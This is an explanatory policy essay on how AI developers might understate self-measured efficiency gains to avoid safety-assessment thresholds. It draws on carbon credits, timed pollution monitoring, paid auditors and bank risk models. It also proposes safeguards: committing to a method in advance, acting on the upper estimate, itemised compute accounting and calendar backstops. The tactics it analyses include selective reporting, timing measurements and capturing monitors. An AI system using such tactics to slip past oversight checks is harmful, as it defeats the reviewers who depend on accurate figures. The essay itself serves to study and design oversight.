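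In November 2011 the Board adopted a new version of the rule that allowed about two-thirds fewer credits. A 2011 paper by the technical panel of the UN climate body (UNFCCC) uses a limit of 1.0%, which is below the lowest ratio in Schneider's data. The new rule did not apply to plants partway through a crediting period. According to *Massive climate subsidies to super greenhouse gas industry to continue*, a campaigners' press release on PR Newswire, the Board renewed one Korean project under the old rule at the same meeting, which would give it up to 4.3 million credits for less than two years. The European Union stopped accepting HFC-23 credits in its own carbon market in 2013.

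In *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, a reply to Schneider's paper of the same main title, Calel (2011) argues that a better baseline would not be enough. He describes a company that would build a polluting plant only if it expected credits for cleaning up the pollution. The Board would prefer that the plant not be built, and might threaten to refuse the credits. But once the plant is running, the company would release all the pollution if refused credits, so the Board is better off granting them. The company knows this and builds the plant. The Board cannot stop the company from exploiting the scheme, even though it knows exactly what would have happened without the credits.

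This argument applies less to existing plants than to new ones, which the HFC-23 rule excluded. But it shows that a threshold needs someone who will enforce it even when doing so has drawbacks. A developer that sets its own threshold faces a simpler version of this problem, because it can change the threshold when the obligation becomes inconvenient.

Carmakers and plants seeking credits benefit when their improvements look large, while a developer near a trigger benefits when its improvement looks small. An inflated baseline helps all of them. The plants had to produce real gas to keep their waste ratios high, whereas a developer could change K just by analysing the same data differently.

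The two plants that temporarily could not earn credits also suggest a way to check a developer. The developer could apply its method for calculating K to models too small to trigger any obligation. If the gains in those models were consistently larger than in models near the trigger, it would have to explain the difference. The difference could have a technical cause, since efficiency gains change with scale.

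### Air monitors that run every sixth day

US counties have to keep particle pollution, the fine dust and soot in outdoor air, within federal limits. Counties that fail face stricter rules for their factories and can lose federal highway funding. To save money, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lets many monitoring sites take a sample only once every six days, which costs about $21,000 a year per site, compared with $41,000 for daily sampling. The EPA publishes the sampling dates for the whole year in advance, so local governments and factories know on which days the air will be tested.

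*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used a NASA satellite to compare pollution on monitored days with pollution on the other five days of each six-day cycle. The satellite passes over at about 10:30 each morning and estimates particle pollution from how the particles scatter and absorb sunlight. In the areas around 1,193 monitoring sites, it detected 1.6% less pollution on monitored days than on unmonitored days between 2001 and 2013. Pollution did not differ significantly among the unmonitored days.

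The average gap was about as large as the difference between weekdays and weekends, but it varied with the risk of breaking the limit. It was over 7% when a county's particle level in the previous month exceeded the value of the annual limit, and there was no gap when recent levels had been far below the limit.

Innocent explanations are unlikely, since neither weather nor the working week follows a six-day cycle. Zou also found no gap in places where nobody had a reason to respond to the schedule. These were the areas around sites that took samples every day, and around more than 800 sites that mostly followed the six-day calendar but measured pollutants that have no regulatory limit.

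After some monitoring sites closed, the gap in pollution between monitored and unmonitored days disappeared near them, because pollution rose on days that would have been monitored and barely changed on the others. This suggests that people had been cutting pollution on monitored days, not moving it to unmonitored ones.

It is harder to tell who was responsible. Zou points to local governments, because the EPA judges whole counties and local agencies follow air quality from day to day. Factories rarely have the previous month's readings, and many of them would find it hard to coordinate on their own. To test this, Zou examined the public warnings that local governments issue when the air is bad, asking people to drive less and save energy. Between 2004 and 2013, governments were about 10% more likely to issue a warning on a monitoring day. Earlier research found that such warnings reduced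 traffic in the San Francisco Bay Area by 3% to 3.5%.

These warnings probably explain only a small part of the gap, because the schedule influenced about 100 of the 6,232 warnings Zou studied. Some factories may also have contributed to the gap. Large gaps were more common in counties with many wood-product manufacturers, which use only about 60% of their capacity and can move work to another day fairly easily. This is a correlation, and Zou did not observe what any factory did.

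Some local agencies may also have avoided recording bad air by shutting off their monitors. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) tested more than 1,300 US monitors for strategically timed shutdowns and found clusters of suspicious monitors in 14 metropolitan areas.

A developer has more control over timing than these counties, which knew the schedule but did not choose it. A 1.6% difference in K would matter only for a model very close to its trigger, but Tarn's K doubled between the end of pre-training and the end of reinforcement learning. All of Zou's county readings could have been accurate, and Tarn's early figure would have been too.

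Timing should be easier to check for AI than for air pollution in one respect, because a developer can store each version of a model and let someone measure it later, while nobody can sample the air from a past day. But outsiders have no equivalent of satellite monitoring for models that stay inside a company, so this works only if the developer keeps the versions and gives access to them.

More frequent measurement also helped. Around sites that sampled every third day, the gap was below 0.3% and not statistically significant. Zou warns that people can still exploit this schedule, because he found a significant gap at such sites when they were far from any daily monitor.

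### Auditors who worked for the plants

In 1996 a court in the Indian state of Gujarat ordered highly polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid a private auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure the pollution and send a report to the state regulator. The written rules included safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports.

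Before starting the experiment in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues heard from regulators, auditors and plants that the audit reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500 at the time) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost around 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

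The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions around Gujarat's two largest cities. Duflo and colleagues randomly chose about half of them for a new system in 2009 and 2010, while the others went on hiring their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant.
- A central pool paid every auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
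- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings in unannounced back-checks, typically within two weeks of the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made back-checks at plants under the old system, without telling the auditors in advance. For particles from factory boilers, which had a limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre, the results were very different from the auditors' reports:

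| Particle readings at plants under the old system | Auditors' reports | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Above the limit | 7% | 59% |
| Between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 19% |

Across all the pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

The readings clustered just below the limit because the plants were paying for a passing result. A plant could choose an auditor known for leniency and replace one who reported a violation. It gained little from a reading far below the limit, which might have looked suspicious. An auditor who had not taken a measurement could write down a figure that narrowly passed. This would also explain why the back-checks found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported, since an auditor had to take measurements to show that a plant was very clean.

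Honest reports could cluster in a similar way if plants spent just enough on pollution control to meet the limit, or if the regulator had set the limit at a level most plants could barely meet. But the back-checks did not cluster near the limit, as they would have in either case.

Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a violation as compliance. Fifteen audit firms worked under both systems in 2010, and these firms reported more violations at plants in the new system, so the improvement was not just due to better auditors joining it. The improvement was incomplete, as 39% of particle readings in the new system still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of readings in the back-checks.

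Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. This fits the regulator's enforcement record, which gave the dirtiest plants the most to fear from accurate reports. The regulator ordered or threatened closure in fewer than 10% of its actions against plants just over the limit, but in more than 70% of those against plants at over ten times the limit.

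Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from changing who paid the auditors. Reported pollution rose sharply in the new system when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not test it separately. They doubt that higher pay would have done much without back-checks, because auditors could have kept the money and changed nothing. They tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300.

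A developer that measures its own K is even less independent than an auditor in Gujarat, who worked for a separate company and could lose its licence. The same audit firms reported differently when their incentives changed, which is a reason not to rely on the good character of a developer's researchers. An outside evaluator paid by the developer could have the same conflict of interest as the auditors.

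Back-checks would be harder for effective compute than for factory pollution. The engineering colleges used the same equipment and standard procedures as the auditors, and the regulator had set the limit for each pollutant. Someone who repeated a developer's measurement of K could still disagree with the developer about the method, even with full access to its data.

The experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers acknowledge that the colleges might eventually have begun to collude with the auditors. Research from China suggests another way around independent assignment, which is to give the monitor other work. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* studied firms that the authorities had assigned to run air-monitoring stations in Chinese cities. The cities had no say in the assignment, but some then signed other contracts with the firms, and air pollution dropped noticeably around the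 time they did so.

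## What the cases share and how serious the risk is

In all five cases, whoever supplies or influences a number also has something to lose if that number is unfavorable. The cases differ in how much is at stake and in whether anyone can check the number later.

| Case | Who measures | Cost of an unfavourable figure | Main levers | Does reality later expose an error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold trigger | The developer | A full safety assessment, perhaps a pause in training | Baseline, metric, timing | No |
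| Doubling threshold | The developer | Security work, logging, outside review | Earlier rate, AI's share of the speedup | Partly, and late |
| Bank risk models | The bank | More capital or smaller trading positions | Inputs that require judgement | Yes, through defaults and trading losses |
| Car emissions | Test facilities the carmaker pays | Fines or costlier engineering | Test preparation, starting level | Yes, through fuel use |
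| Pollution and carbon credits | The plant, its auditor or a local agency | Cleaner operation, penalties or lost credits | Waste ratio, timing, choice of auditor | Sometimes, through satellites and back-checks |

The evidence of distortion is strong outside AI because researchers could compare what people did when they had something to gain with what they did when they had nothing to gain. German banks' estimates were much more accurate for loans that did not yet affect their capital, and two chemical plants produced less waste gas when they could not earn credits for it. Nobody has made such a comparison for AI developers.

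These cases may also make self-measurement look worse than it is. Researchers tend to study an industry when they already suspect a problem, and self-measured thresholds that work well attract little attention. The older cases show that distortion can become widespread when it is profitable, but they don't show how often this happens.

### When understatement pays

The argument that self-measured thresholds pose a serious risk has four premises: crossing a threshold is costly, the developer has discretion over the measurement, outsiders rarely detect how it uses that discretion, and the resulting delay causes harm. The first three determine the developer's incentive. Understatement pays if

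V > p × F

V is what the developer gains by avoiding or postponing the obligation, p is the probability that someone detects the understatement and can prove it, and F is what the developer then loses in fines, customers and reputation. Harm to other people affects the developer's calculation only if it increases F. The inequality also leaves out honesty, so it describes a temptation and does not predict what any particular company will do.

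Uncertainty about the right method makes p smaller, but mainly when a developer understates its gains by choosing the method that gives the lowest result. Suppose Tarn, the invented developer, has a new model with a K of 5 by a neutral measurer's estimate, and an assessment is triggered at 4. Tarn tries five defensible methods and reports the lowest result. If the results typically differ from the neutral figure by about 10%, and their errors are independent, the lowest will usually be around 4.5, which triggers an assessment. If they typically differ by about 40%, the lowest will be around 3.4, which doesn't. A reviewer who repeats Tarn's chosen method will also get 3.4.

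Now suppose Tarn makes up the figure of 3.4. A reviewer who repeats the method Tarn claims to have used will get something close to 5. Tarn can't explain the gap by saying that different methods give different answers, because the reviewer used the same one.

Some invented probabilities show how much this matters. Suppose avoiding the assessment is worth $10 million to Tarn, the penalty for proven understatement is $100 million, and there is a 30% chance of a thorough review. The review exposes a false figure 90% of the time. It establishes that a selective figure was unreasonable 50% of the time if the methods mostly agree, but only 5% of the time if they disagree widely. The expected penalties are:

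| | Methods mostly agree | Methods disagree widely |
|---|---|---|
| False figure | $27 million | $27 million |
| Selective figure | $15 million | $1.5 million |

Only the selective figure in the right-hand column is worth the risk for $10 million. The gap is probably wider in practice, because people forgive a debatable choice more easily than a lie.

This fits most of what researchers found in banking, where approved models stayed in place and the estimates still came out low. Auditors in Gujarat often reported readings that were far from the truth, but nobody there had been repeating the measurements, so lying was about as safe as choosing selectively.

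### How well the premises hold up

Crossing some thresholds burdens a developer much more than crossing others. The ASL-3 protections that Anthropic activated in 2025 included more than 100 security controls, along with classifiers that check what users ask and what the model answers, and they required a moderate amount of extra computation. Under the same policy, a high K could have stopped a training run. Crossing the doubling threshold has been much less burdensome so far. It calls for ambitious security research, but Anthropic had already launched those projects by April 2026, seven months before it announced that it had crossed. Zinner reports that the company was still "evaluating the implications" after the announcement. V was probably small here, and it may even have been negative if investors welcomed the news.

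Developers almost certainly have discretion when they measure their own thresholds. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that confidently ruling out an earlier version of its automated research threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The threshold's wording was also ambiguous. Version 3.0 of the policy referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one, which could mean either twice the progress or twice the productivity of researchers. On 2 April, the company clarified that it meant progress.

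Five days later, Anthropic published its *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* (2026), in which staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive. By that estimate, the company would have crossed the threshold if the threshold had referred to productivity. Anthropic had good reasons for its clarification. Progress was the more natural reading, readers had asked about the ambiguity, and a doubling of productivity is a much weaker sign of runaway progress. Even so, whether the company had crossed the threshold depended more on the meaning of one phrase than on any measurement.

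The premise about detection is true of AI, except that outsiders can find a discrepancy if the developer gives them access. METR found that Anthropic had publicly described an acceleration of 1.97 as less than 2, but it could do so only because Anthropic had shared the private report. The public learned of the discrepancy 83 days after the public version came out.

The terms of such access affect how much readers can learn from a review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. To its credit, Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But when a company has a veto, readers who see no review cannot tell whether nobody wrote one or the company blocked it. Brinsa notes that for METR's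 longer study of the pace of progress, the evaluators neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. They could analyse the scores Anthropic gave them but not measure them again.

Efficiency gains may become harder to check, even for insiders. Zinner quotes a warning in Anthropic's share filing that the company "may lose visibility across certain processes" as Claude does more of its research. A company that does not fully understand how it made an efficiency gain will have trouble measuring it, even if its staff are honest.

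In banking and the car industry, real-world results eventually exposed the errors, but the prospect of exposure did not prevent them. German banks' estimates stayed too low for five years while defaults accumulated, and the gap between official and actual fuel use widened for most of a decade. Late exposure is a weak deterrent, especially for executives who may have left by then, and AI developers face less exposure than banks and carmakers did.

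The premise that delay causes harm is the least certain. A safety assessment prevents harm only if it reveals a problem and the developer acts on it. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, so an earlier finding that the company had crossed its threshold might have done little more than give the public an earlier warning.

Delay becomes more dangerous as progress speeds up. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, it grows threefold during a six-month delay. If progress is twice as fast, or 81-fold a year, it grows ninefold in the same six months. Cotra argues that the acceleration may also compound, and what she calls a naive extrapolation would lead to superintelligence within a year. If she is even roughly right, a delay of a few months would take up a large part of the time left to prepare.

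The harm also builds up differently than in the older cases. Every extra ton of carbon dioxide does some damage, so outsiders can add up the damage from carmakers' exaggerations. Most missed AI assessments would probably do no harm because the model was safe, but a single one could be disastrous. A long record of harmless delays is therefore only weak evidence that delay is safe.

### Reasons for developers not to understate

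AI companies make money by convincing customers and investors that their models are improving quickly, and their leaders have said so publicly. Brinsa writes that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, urged AI companies to slow down because their models were doing more and more of the work of creating their successors. Mowshowitz was surprised that METR's findings surprised so many people, because those with inside information had been giving the same warning for some time. It would be odd for a company to hide its acceleration while its chief executive publicly worried about it.

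This is strong evidence against the idea that developers conceal progress in general. It is weaker evidence about specific figures, because a company can advertise a model as its best ever and also find that its K is below 4, as Anthropic did with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Customers care about what a model can do for them and don't need to know its K. Commercial pressure best deters understatement when investors and safety reviewers see the same figure, and a company that gives them different figures creates evidence against itself.

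Developers also profit from efficiency whether or not they report it. Ball argued in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* (2024) that they would try to use less compute even without regulation, because compute costs money. He contrasted this with rules for banks above a certain size, where the general desire of companies to grow gives them a reason to exceed the limit. Developers have no similar reason to use more compute than they need, so he concluded that a compute threshold only strengthens an existing incentive.

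Ball was writing about raw compute, where a more efficient developer can stay under the threshold without misreporting anything. Effective compute differs because it also counts efficiency gains. Suppose Tarn finds a method that halves the cost of a $400 million training run. If it trains an equally good model for $200 million, K does not rise. If it spends the full $400 million on a better model, K rises and Tarn may owe an assessment. In either case, the method is worth far more than the $10 million Tarn would save by avoiding the assessment, so Tarn is unlikely to leave it unused. But Tarn gets the full benefit without publishing an efficiency figure. Although Ball's point is a strong reason to doubt that developers will hold back their research, it gives little reason to expect them to report it accurately.

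A developer with a voluntary policy can also change the rule instead of the measurement. In May 2025, shortly before it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the security standard that ASL-3 required. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the attackers it covered, and the revision excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the dangers ASL-3 addresses did not depend much on the few employees capable of stealing a model. The company made the change openly, so it had no need to exaggerate its security.

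A developer that can revise its rule openly has less reason to lie, but it may still have reason to report selectively. If public criticism of a revision would cost Tarn the equivalent of $5 million, revising the rule is cheaper than reporting a false figure, which carries an expected penalty of $27 million. Reporting a selective figure is cheaper still, at $1.5 million. An open revision can weaken safety just as much as an understatement would, but people can see it and object.

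Employees could also object to an understatement. Anthropic lets staff report suspected violations of its policy anonymously, with a choice of recipients, and promises to protect them from retaliation. It also promises not to use contracts to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. At least 200 employees receive the full Risk Reports. Until July 2026, all staff with regular clearance received them, but Anthropic decided that some of the information was too sensitive to share so widely as the company grew.

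These protections make lying riskier, because the people who ran the measurement would know that the published figure was false. They do less to prevent selective reporting. If the policy allows more than one baseline, an employee who thinks the company should have used a different one has a technical disagreement but no violation to report. Employees who own shares may also prefer to avoid a delay. And a secret can last for years even in a large company. At Volkswagen, outside researchers found the discrepancy by testing cars on the road.

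Some developers have also adopted safeguards before anyone showed that their models had crossed a threshold. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections in May 2025, although it had not determined that the model needed them. It wanted to develop and test the protections early and reserved the right to remove them if the model turned out to be below the threshold.

The decision was slightly less generous than it sounds, because Anthropic's policy required the protections both if a model reached the threshold and if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it. Anthropic had ruled out the need for ASL-3 for its previous model and could have tried to argue that Opus 4 was also far enough below, but it chose not to. It later did something similar for automated research. Anthropic explains that, starting with the launch of Claude Opus 4.5, it committed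 to publish a report on the risk of sabotage for every frontier model that was clearly more capable, instead of relying only on its judgement that the models had not crossed the threshold.

These are the best examples of a developer acting against its narrow interest. They also show that the wording of a rule can change the incentive, because it determines whether uncertainty helps a developer avoid the rule. Under the ASL-3 rule, doubt about a model's abilities was a reason to add protections. Under the fourfold trigger, a developer that was unsure whether K had reached 4 could carry on without an assessment.

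### Why developers also inflate benchmark scores

The best-known complaint about AI developers' figures is that they are too high. Companies train their models for particular benchmarks, which raises their scores without making the models much better at anything else. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) analyses this as a game. Each developer's model has a certain underlying quality, and the developer decides how much effort to spend on the benchmark. It gets a reward that depends on its rank, minus the cost of the effort.

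They prove that with ordinary benchmarks this game generally has no stable outcome. When two models are close, the developer of the weaker one can overtake with a little extra training, which gives its rival a reason to respond. If one gives up, the other has trained more than it needed to and would rather cut back, which makes overtaking attractive again. The ranking may therefore reflect the developers' effort rather than the quality of their models.

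Chen and colleagues also study a remedy called tune-before-test, in which the evaluator gives every model the same extra training on the task before scoring it. Further training then adds very little. In their case study, a developer would have needed at least 384,668 more steps to change the ranking after 3,000 steps of this shared training. Under fairly mild conditions, the only stable outcome is that no developer puts in extra effort and the models rank by underlying quality.

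A developer can inflate its benchmark scores and still understate its efficiency gains if customers and safety reviewers look at different measures. Tarn could train its model heavily for a public coding leaderboard and calculate K from loss on private text, where that training has little effect or even makes the result worse. If the trigger used the leaderboard score instead, Tarn would have to choose between looking good to customers and avoiding the assessment. For most products, the customers would probably matter more.

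The two distortions can also exist in the same measure at different times. Suppose Tarn releases three models a year apart, with true scores of 100, 110 and 130. Progress has doubled, from 10 points a year to 20. The effect of a four-point inflation depends on which model gets it:

| Scores inflated by 4 points | Reported scores | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100, 110, 130 | 2.0 |
| All three models | 104, 114, 134 | 2.0 |
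| Newest model only | 100, 110, 134 | 2.4 |
| Middle model only | 100, 114, 130 | 1.1 |

If Tarn inflates every score equally, the slope ratio stays the same, but inflating only the middle model's score hides nearly all of the later acceleration. Tarn could do this without planning to hide anything, perhaps by inflating the score to win customers from a rival that year. That score then becomes a high baseline for the next model, much as carmakers' high emissions figures for 2020 made later cuts look larger.

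### The ratchet effect

A target based on past performance can reward people for holding back, a problem the economist Martin Weitzman analysed in 1980. In Soviet factories, a manager who exceeded this year's target could expect planners to set a higher one next year, so a good year made every later bonus harder to earn.

In a simple version of his model, the manager earns a bonus b for each unit above the target. Planners then raise next year's target by a share λ of the excess. If r is the yearly rate at which the manager discounts future income, the real value of producing one more unit is

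b × r / (r + λ)

With a discount rate of 10%, the extra unit is worth only 9% of the bonus if the target rises by the full excess (λ = 1), and 17% if the target rises by half the excess. The manager has little reason to produce the unit, or to let the planners know that the factory could have produced it.

With the fourfold trigger, by contrast, a large gain brings the next assessment closer, but the factor stays at four afterwards. Anthropic's doubling threshold has nearly the opposite effect, because faster progress in the past makes it harder to cross.

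A true ratchet could appear if a regulator limited what developers may train. Suppose it caps effective compute at 100 units and sets each developer's raw compute allowance by dividing 100 by the developer's reported efficiency. If Tarn's true efficiency is 4 and it reports that figure, it may use 25 units of raw compute. If it reports 2 instead, it may use 50 units and can train a model with 200 units of effective compute, twice the legal maximum. Each discovery that Tarn reports would shrink its allowance for that year and every later year.

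Tarn could respond by hiding its discoveries or by making fewer of them. A regulator that wants to slow AI down might not mind less research, but hidden discoveries would defeat the purpose of the cap. Ball's argument about costs applies here too, because efficient methods save money even with a smaller allowance. Tarn would therefore probably keep looking for them and become more secretive about what it finds.

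The effect is weaker when one developer's disclosure changes the rule for everyone. If Anthropic's reports of efficient training led lawmakers to lower the legal compute threshold, its competitors would face the lower threshold too. Anthropic has itself recommended such a change, which suggests that the prospect of a stricter threshold for all developers does not necessarily keep a developer from disclosing its gains.

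### How serious the risk is in three settings

Under today's voluntary policies, deliberate falsification is unlikely because several people would have to keep a secret to avoid obligations that the company could openly revise. Selective reporting is more likely, and the public statement that Anthropic's acceleration was "not yet" a factor of 2 shows what it can look like, whatever the intent. But few obligations still depend on a measured rate of progress, dates and releases trigger most assessments, and Anthropic declared its doubling threshold met when METR's main benchmark estimate was still below 2. The overall risk is low to moderate. It is highest for internal models, which developers can use for months without a release that would force an assessment.

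A law could require developers to report their efficiency gains, or to run a full assessment when K reaches 4. Fines and powers of inspection would make lying riskier. But developers could no longer rewrite an inconvenient rule, so they would have more incentive to understate K. The closest precedent is banking, where estimates used to set capital requirements were 22% to 29% lower than other banks' estimates for the same borrower. If developers lowered K by the same proportion, a model with a true K as high as 5.1 to 5.6 would stay below the trigger of 4. This is only an illustration, since nobody knows whether AI developers would behave like banks.

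The risk in this setting is moderate. Many reports would probably be somewhat low, and a few assessments would come late. But testing costs much less than a frontier model, so a developer has limited reason to understate gains drastically, and a cumulative baseline would capture most of the missed gains at the next model.

The risk is high when the threshold is **a binding limit on training**. A developer that reaches the limit loses an entire model, perhaps while a competitor releases one, and that could easily cost it billions of dollars. JPMorgan's traders faced a similar limit in 2012 and got more room to trade when a new model halved their measured risk. Understatement would also do more harm here than when it only delays an assessment, which might have found nothing. It would allow a model above the limit, which the rule was meant to prevent.

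This judgement is open to doubt, because a government that imposed a binding limit on effective compute would presumably watch a handful of large developers closely, and the developers' staff would know how much was at stake. No developer has yet trained models under such a limit, so the judgement relies on analogy and on the incentives.

Larger fines alone would not solve the problem. If the chance of proving selective reporting is 1.5%, as in Tarn's example, deterring it requires a penalty 67 times as large as the gain. That is about $670 million for an assessment worth $10 million, and more than $130 billion for a model worth $2 billion, which no court is likely to impose. If reviewers checked every report and could prove selective reporting half the time, a penalty of just over $4 billion would be enough for the $2 billion model.

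## Safeguards that could limit understatement

Fines alone cannot deter selective reporting while the chance of proving it stays near 1.5%. Other safeguards can leave a developer fewer results to choose from, require an assessment whatever the value of K, or help outsiders show that a figure was too low. Nobody has tried most of them on effective compute, so the evidence comes mainly from the older cases, arithmetic and the first outside reviews of AI developers.

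### Choosing the method before seeing the result

Before a training run, Tarn could write down how it will calculate K. The document would specify the baseline model, the old method's fitted curve, the test data and their weights, and the stages at which Tarn will measure. This would prevent Tarn from trying several methods and reporting the lowest result.

Committing to one measurement method before seeing any results can make a large difference. In the earlier example, Tarn's model had a neutral K of 5, and five defensible methods typically missed that figure by about 40%. If Tarn reports the lowest of the five results, the reported figure is below the trigger of 4 about 77% of the time. If Tarn commits to one method in advance, this happens about 25% of the time.

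Tarn can often guess which method will produce a low estimate. Its researchers may know, for example, that a comparison with an ordinary Transformer will show a smaller gain than a comparison with an LSTM. German supervisors approved banks' models before the banks used them, and the estimates were still too low. An outside reviewer therefore needs a chance to object to the method before the run starts.

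Tarn can do all this without telling competitors anything. It could publish a cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from the text of the document. Changing one word would change the string, so Tarn could later show a reviewer the document and prove it was the original. The reviewer would have to accept only one hash per model, because otherwise Tarn could publish hashes of several documents and reveal only the most convenient document.

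A developer can prepare for a measurement date it knows in advance. One that has to measure on 1 June, for example, can wait until 2 June to start reinforcement learning, so that the measurement misses any resulting gains. It is safer to tie measurements to events, such as the end of each training stage and the day most employees can use the model. A reviewer could also measure a stored version of the model without warning.

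Anthropic has a reasonable objection to fixing tests in advance. According to its policy's changelog, it stopped using prespecified evaluations in 2024 because they might miss new risks or be too cautious, and because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. This argument is strong for tests of dangerous capabilities but weaker for K, which only determines when to run those tests. Tarn could still improve its method if it published the old and new results side by side and acted on the higher one until its next full assessment.

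### Counting from the last full assessment

Tarn should compare each new model with the last one it fully assessed. This prevents a series of small steps from adding up to a large change without setting off the trigger. Both version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and Google's current framework include some form of this comparison.

Developers should compare each new model directly with the last assessed model, because errors compound when they multiply estimates from successive steps. Suppose Tarn trains three models after an assessed one, each with twice the effective compute of the model before it, but reports each increase as 1.5 times. Multiplying the reported increases gives 3.4 times, although the real total is 8. If Tarn instead compares the third model directly with the assessed one and understates the increase by the same 25%, it reports 6 times and must carry out an assessment.

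A distant baseline is harder to compare against, because the old method's curve has to be extrapolated further and the old tests may have become too easy to separate the models. Frequent full assessments limit this problem because each one supplies a new baseline. The rule also has to define a full assessment, or Tarn could reset the count with a cursory one.

### Acting on the upper estimate

Tarn could also report every result its methods produce and be required to provide an assessment if the highest reaches 4. Uncertainty would then make an assessment more likely instead of less.

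With five methods that typically miss by 40%, the highest result is usually about 1.5 times the neutral figure, so Tarn would typically need an assessment once its true K reached 2.7. If the methods missed by only 10%, it would typically need one at 3.6. Tarn could therefore postpone assessments honestly by measuring more accurately, which is a much better incentive than it has now.

The extra work is moderate. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, a fourfold gain takes 7.6 months and a 2.7-fold gain takes 5.4 months, so Tarn would run about 2.2 assessments a year instead of 1.6.

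The same rule would have changed Anthropic's finding on the pace of its progress. In April 2026 its slope ratios ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, so the upper end was far above the required doubling. Anthropic could still have argued that AI had not caused the acceleration, but it would have had to rely on that argument alone.

A developer could keep the upper end low by leaving out methods that give high results. The reviewer should be able to add methods to the list before the run, and the list should always include the efficiency figure that Tarn uses to plan its own training. Someone could also add an absurd method that puts every model over the threshold. Agreeing on a written reason for each method before anyone knows the result would limit both risks.

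Acting on the upper estimate is harder to justify when doing so would halt training. A developer could lose a model worth billions because one of five methods gave a high estimate. For a binding limit, a high upper estimate should lead to a short pause and an independent measurement that determines whether training continues.

### Seven principles for counting compute

A developer that calculates K by multiplying raw compute by an efficiency factor can also lower the raw count. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes seven rules for laws that depend on how much money or compute a developer uses.

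| Principle | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Count all the compute and technical costs of developing the model | Developers leave out teacher models, data preparation or abandoned versions |
| Exclude the cost of open resources that others provide free | Nobody can trace the cost of every public dataset or model |
| Exclude work done only to reduce risks to society | Safety testing would push a developer towards the threshold |
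| Allow reasonable estimates | Some figures are unavailable, such as the compute behind another company's model |
| Require an itemised report that others can audit | Exclusions and estimates stay hidden |
| Set separate thresholds for cost and compute | Developers can trade one for the other |
| Update thresholds and standards regularly | Technology changes faster than the rules |

The first principle closes the largest gap. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million. That figure left out the cost of training the stronger model used to teach it. Tarn's small distilled model has a K of 0.6 if Tarn counts only the final training run, and 6.6 if it also counts the teacher's compute.

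According to Casper and colleagues, the Frontier Model Forum, a group of large AI companies, recommends a narrower rule that counts only end-to-end training and leaves out discarded branches and repeated computations. One practical reason for this is that research for one model often helps several others, and no method of dividing it among them is obviously right. But a developer that wanted a low count could then move more of its work into the exempt categories.

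Two of the exemptions need safeguards. A company could openly release a half-finished model, then build on it and leave the first half out of its count, so Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators might still count anything the same developer released in roughly the previous six months. The exemption for safety work gives companies a reason to relabel ordinary improvements as safety work. Training that makes a model follow instructions more reliably, for instance, may make it both safer and more capable. Casper and colleagues would therefore require an auditable explanation of why the work did not also increase capability.

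The principles apply to raw compute and cost but do not provide an efficiency factor. The itemised report would be the most useful part to borrow for K. Tarn would list every small training run behind its old curve, every run it left out, each change to the weights, and how much each decision changed K. A reviewer could then see whether ten supposedly independent choices had all lowered the result. The report would reveal a lot about Tarn's research, so a confidential version for reviewers is reasonable.

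### Backstops that need no efficiency estimate

A developer can also promise a full assessment when effective compute grows fourfold, when raw compute passes a limit, when a model does much better on a short set of capability tests, or when six months have passed, whichever comes first. It could then avoid an assessment only while none of the four conditions had been met.

Suppose Tarn completed its last full assessment on 10 January and finishes a new model on 20 June. A neutral measurer would put K at 4.8, but Tarn reports 3.5.

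| Measure | Tarn's result | Trigger | Assessment due? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective compute | 3.5× reported | 4× | No |
| Raw compute | 2.2× | 3× | No |
| Short capability tests | Largest gain 8 points | 10 points | No |
| Time since last assessment | Six months on 10 July | Six months | Yes, on 10 July |

The low figure gains Tarn 20 days. If Tarn had finished the model on 1 February, the same figure would have gained it more than five months. A calendar limit therefore reduces the benefit of understating K but doesn't remove it, much as the output floor limits what a bank can gain by using its own risk model.

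A fixed interval between assessments is less protective when progress is faster. If effective compute grows 81-fold a year, limiting growth between assessments to fourfold would require an assessment about every 3.8 months. That is close to the three-month schedule that Anthropic found unworkable. As a compromise, developers could run short automated tests every month and full assessments less often.

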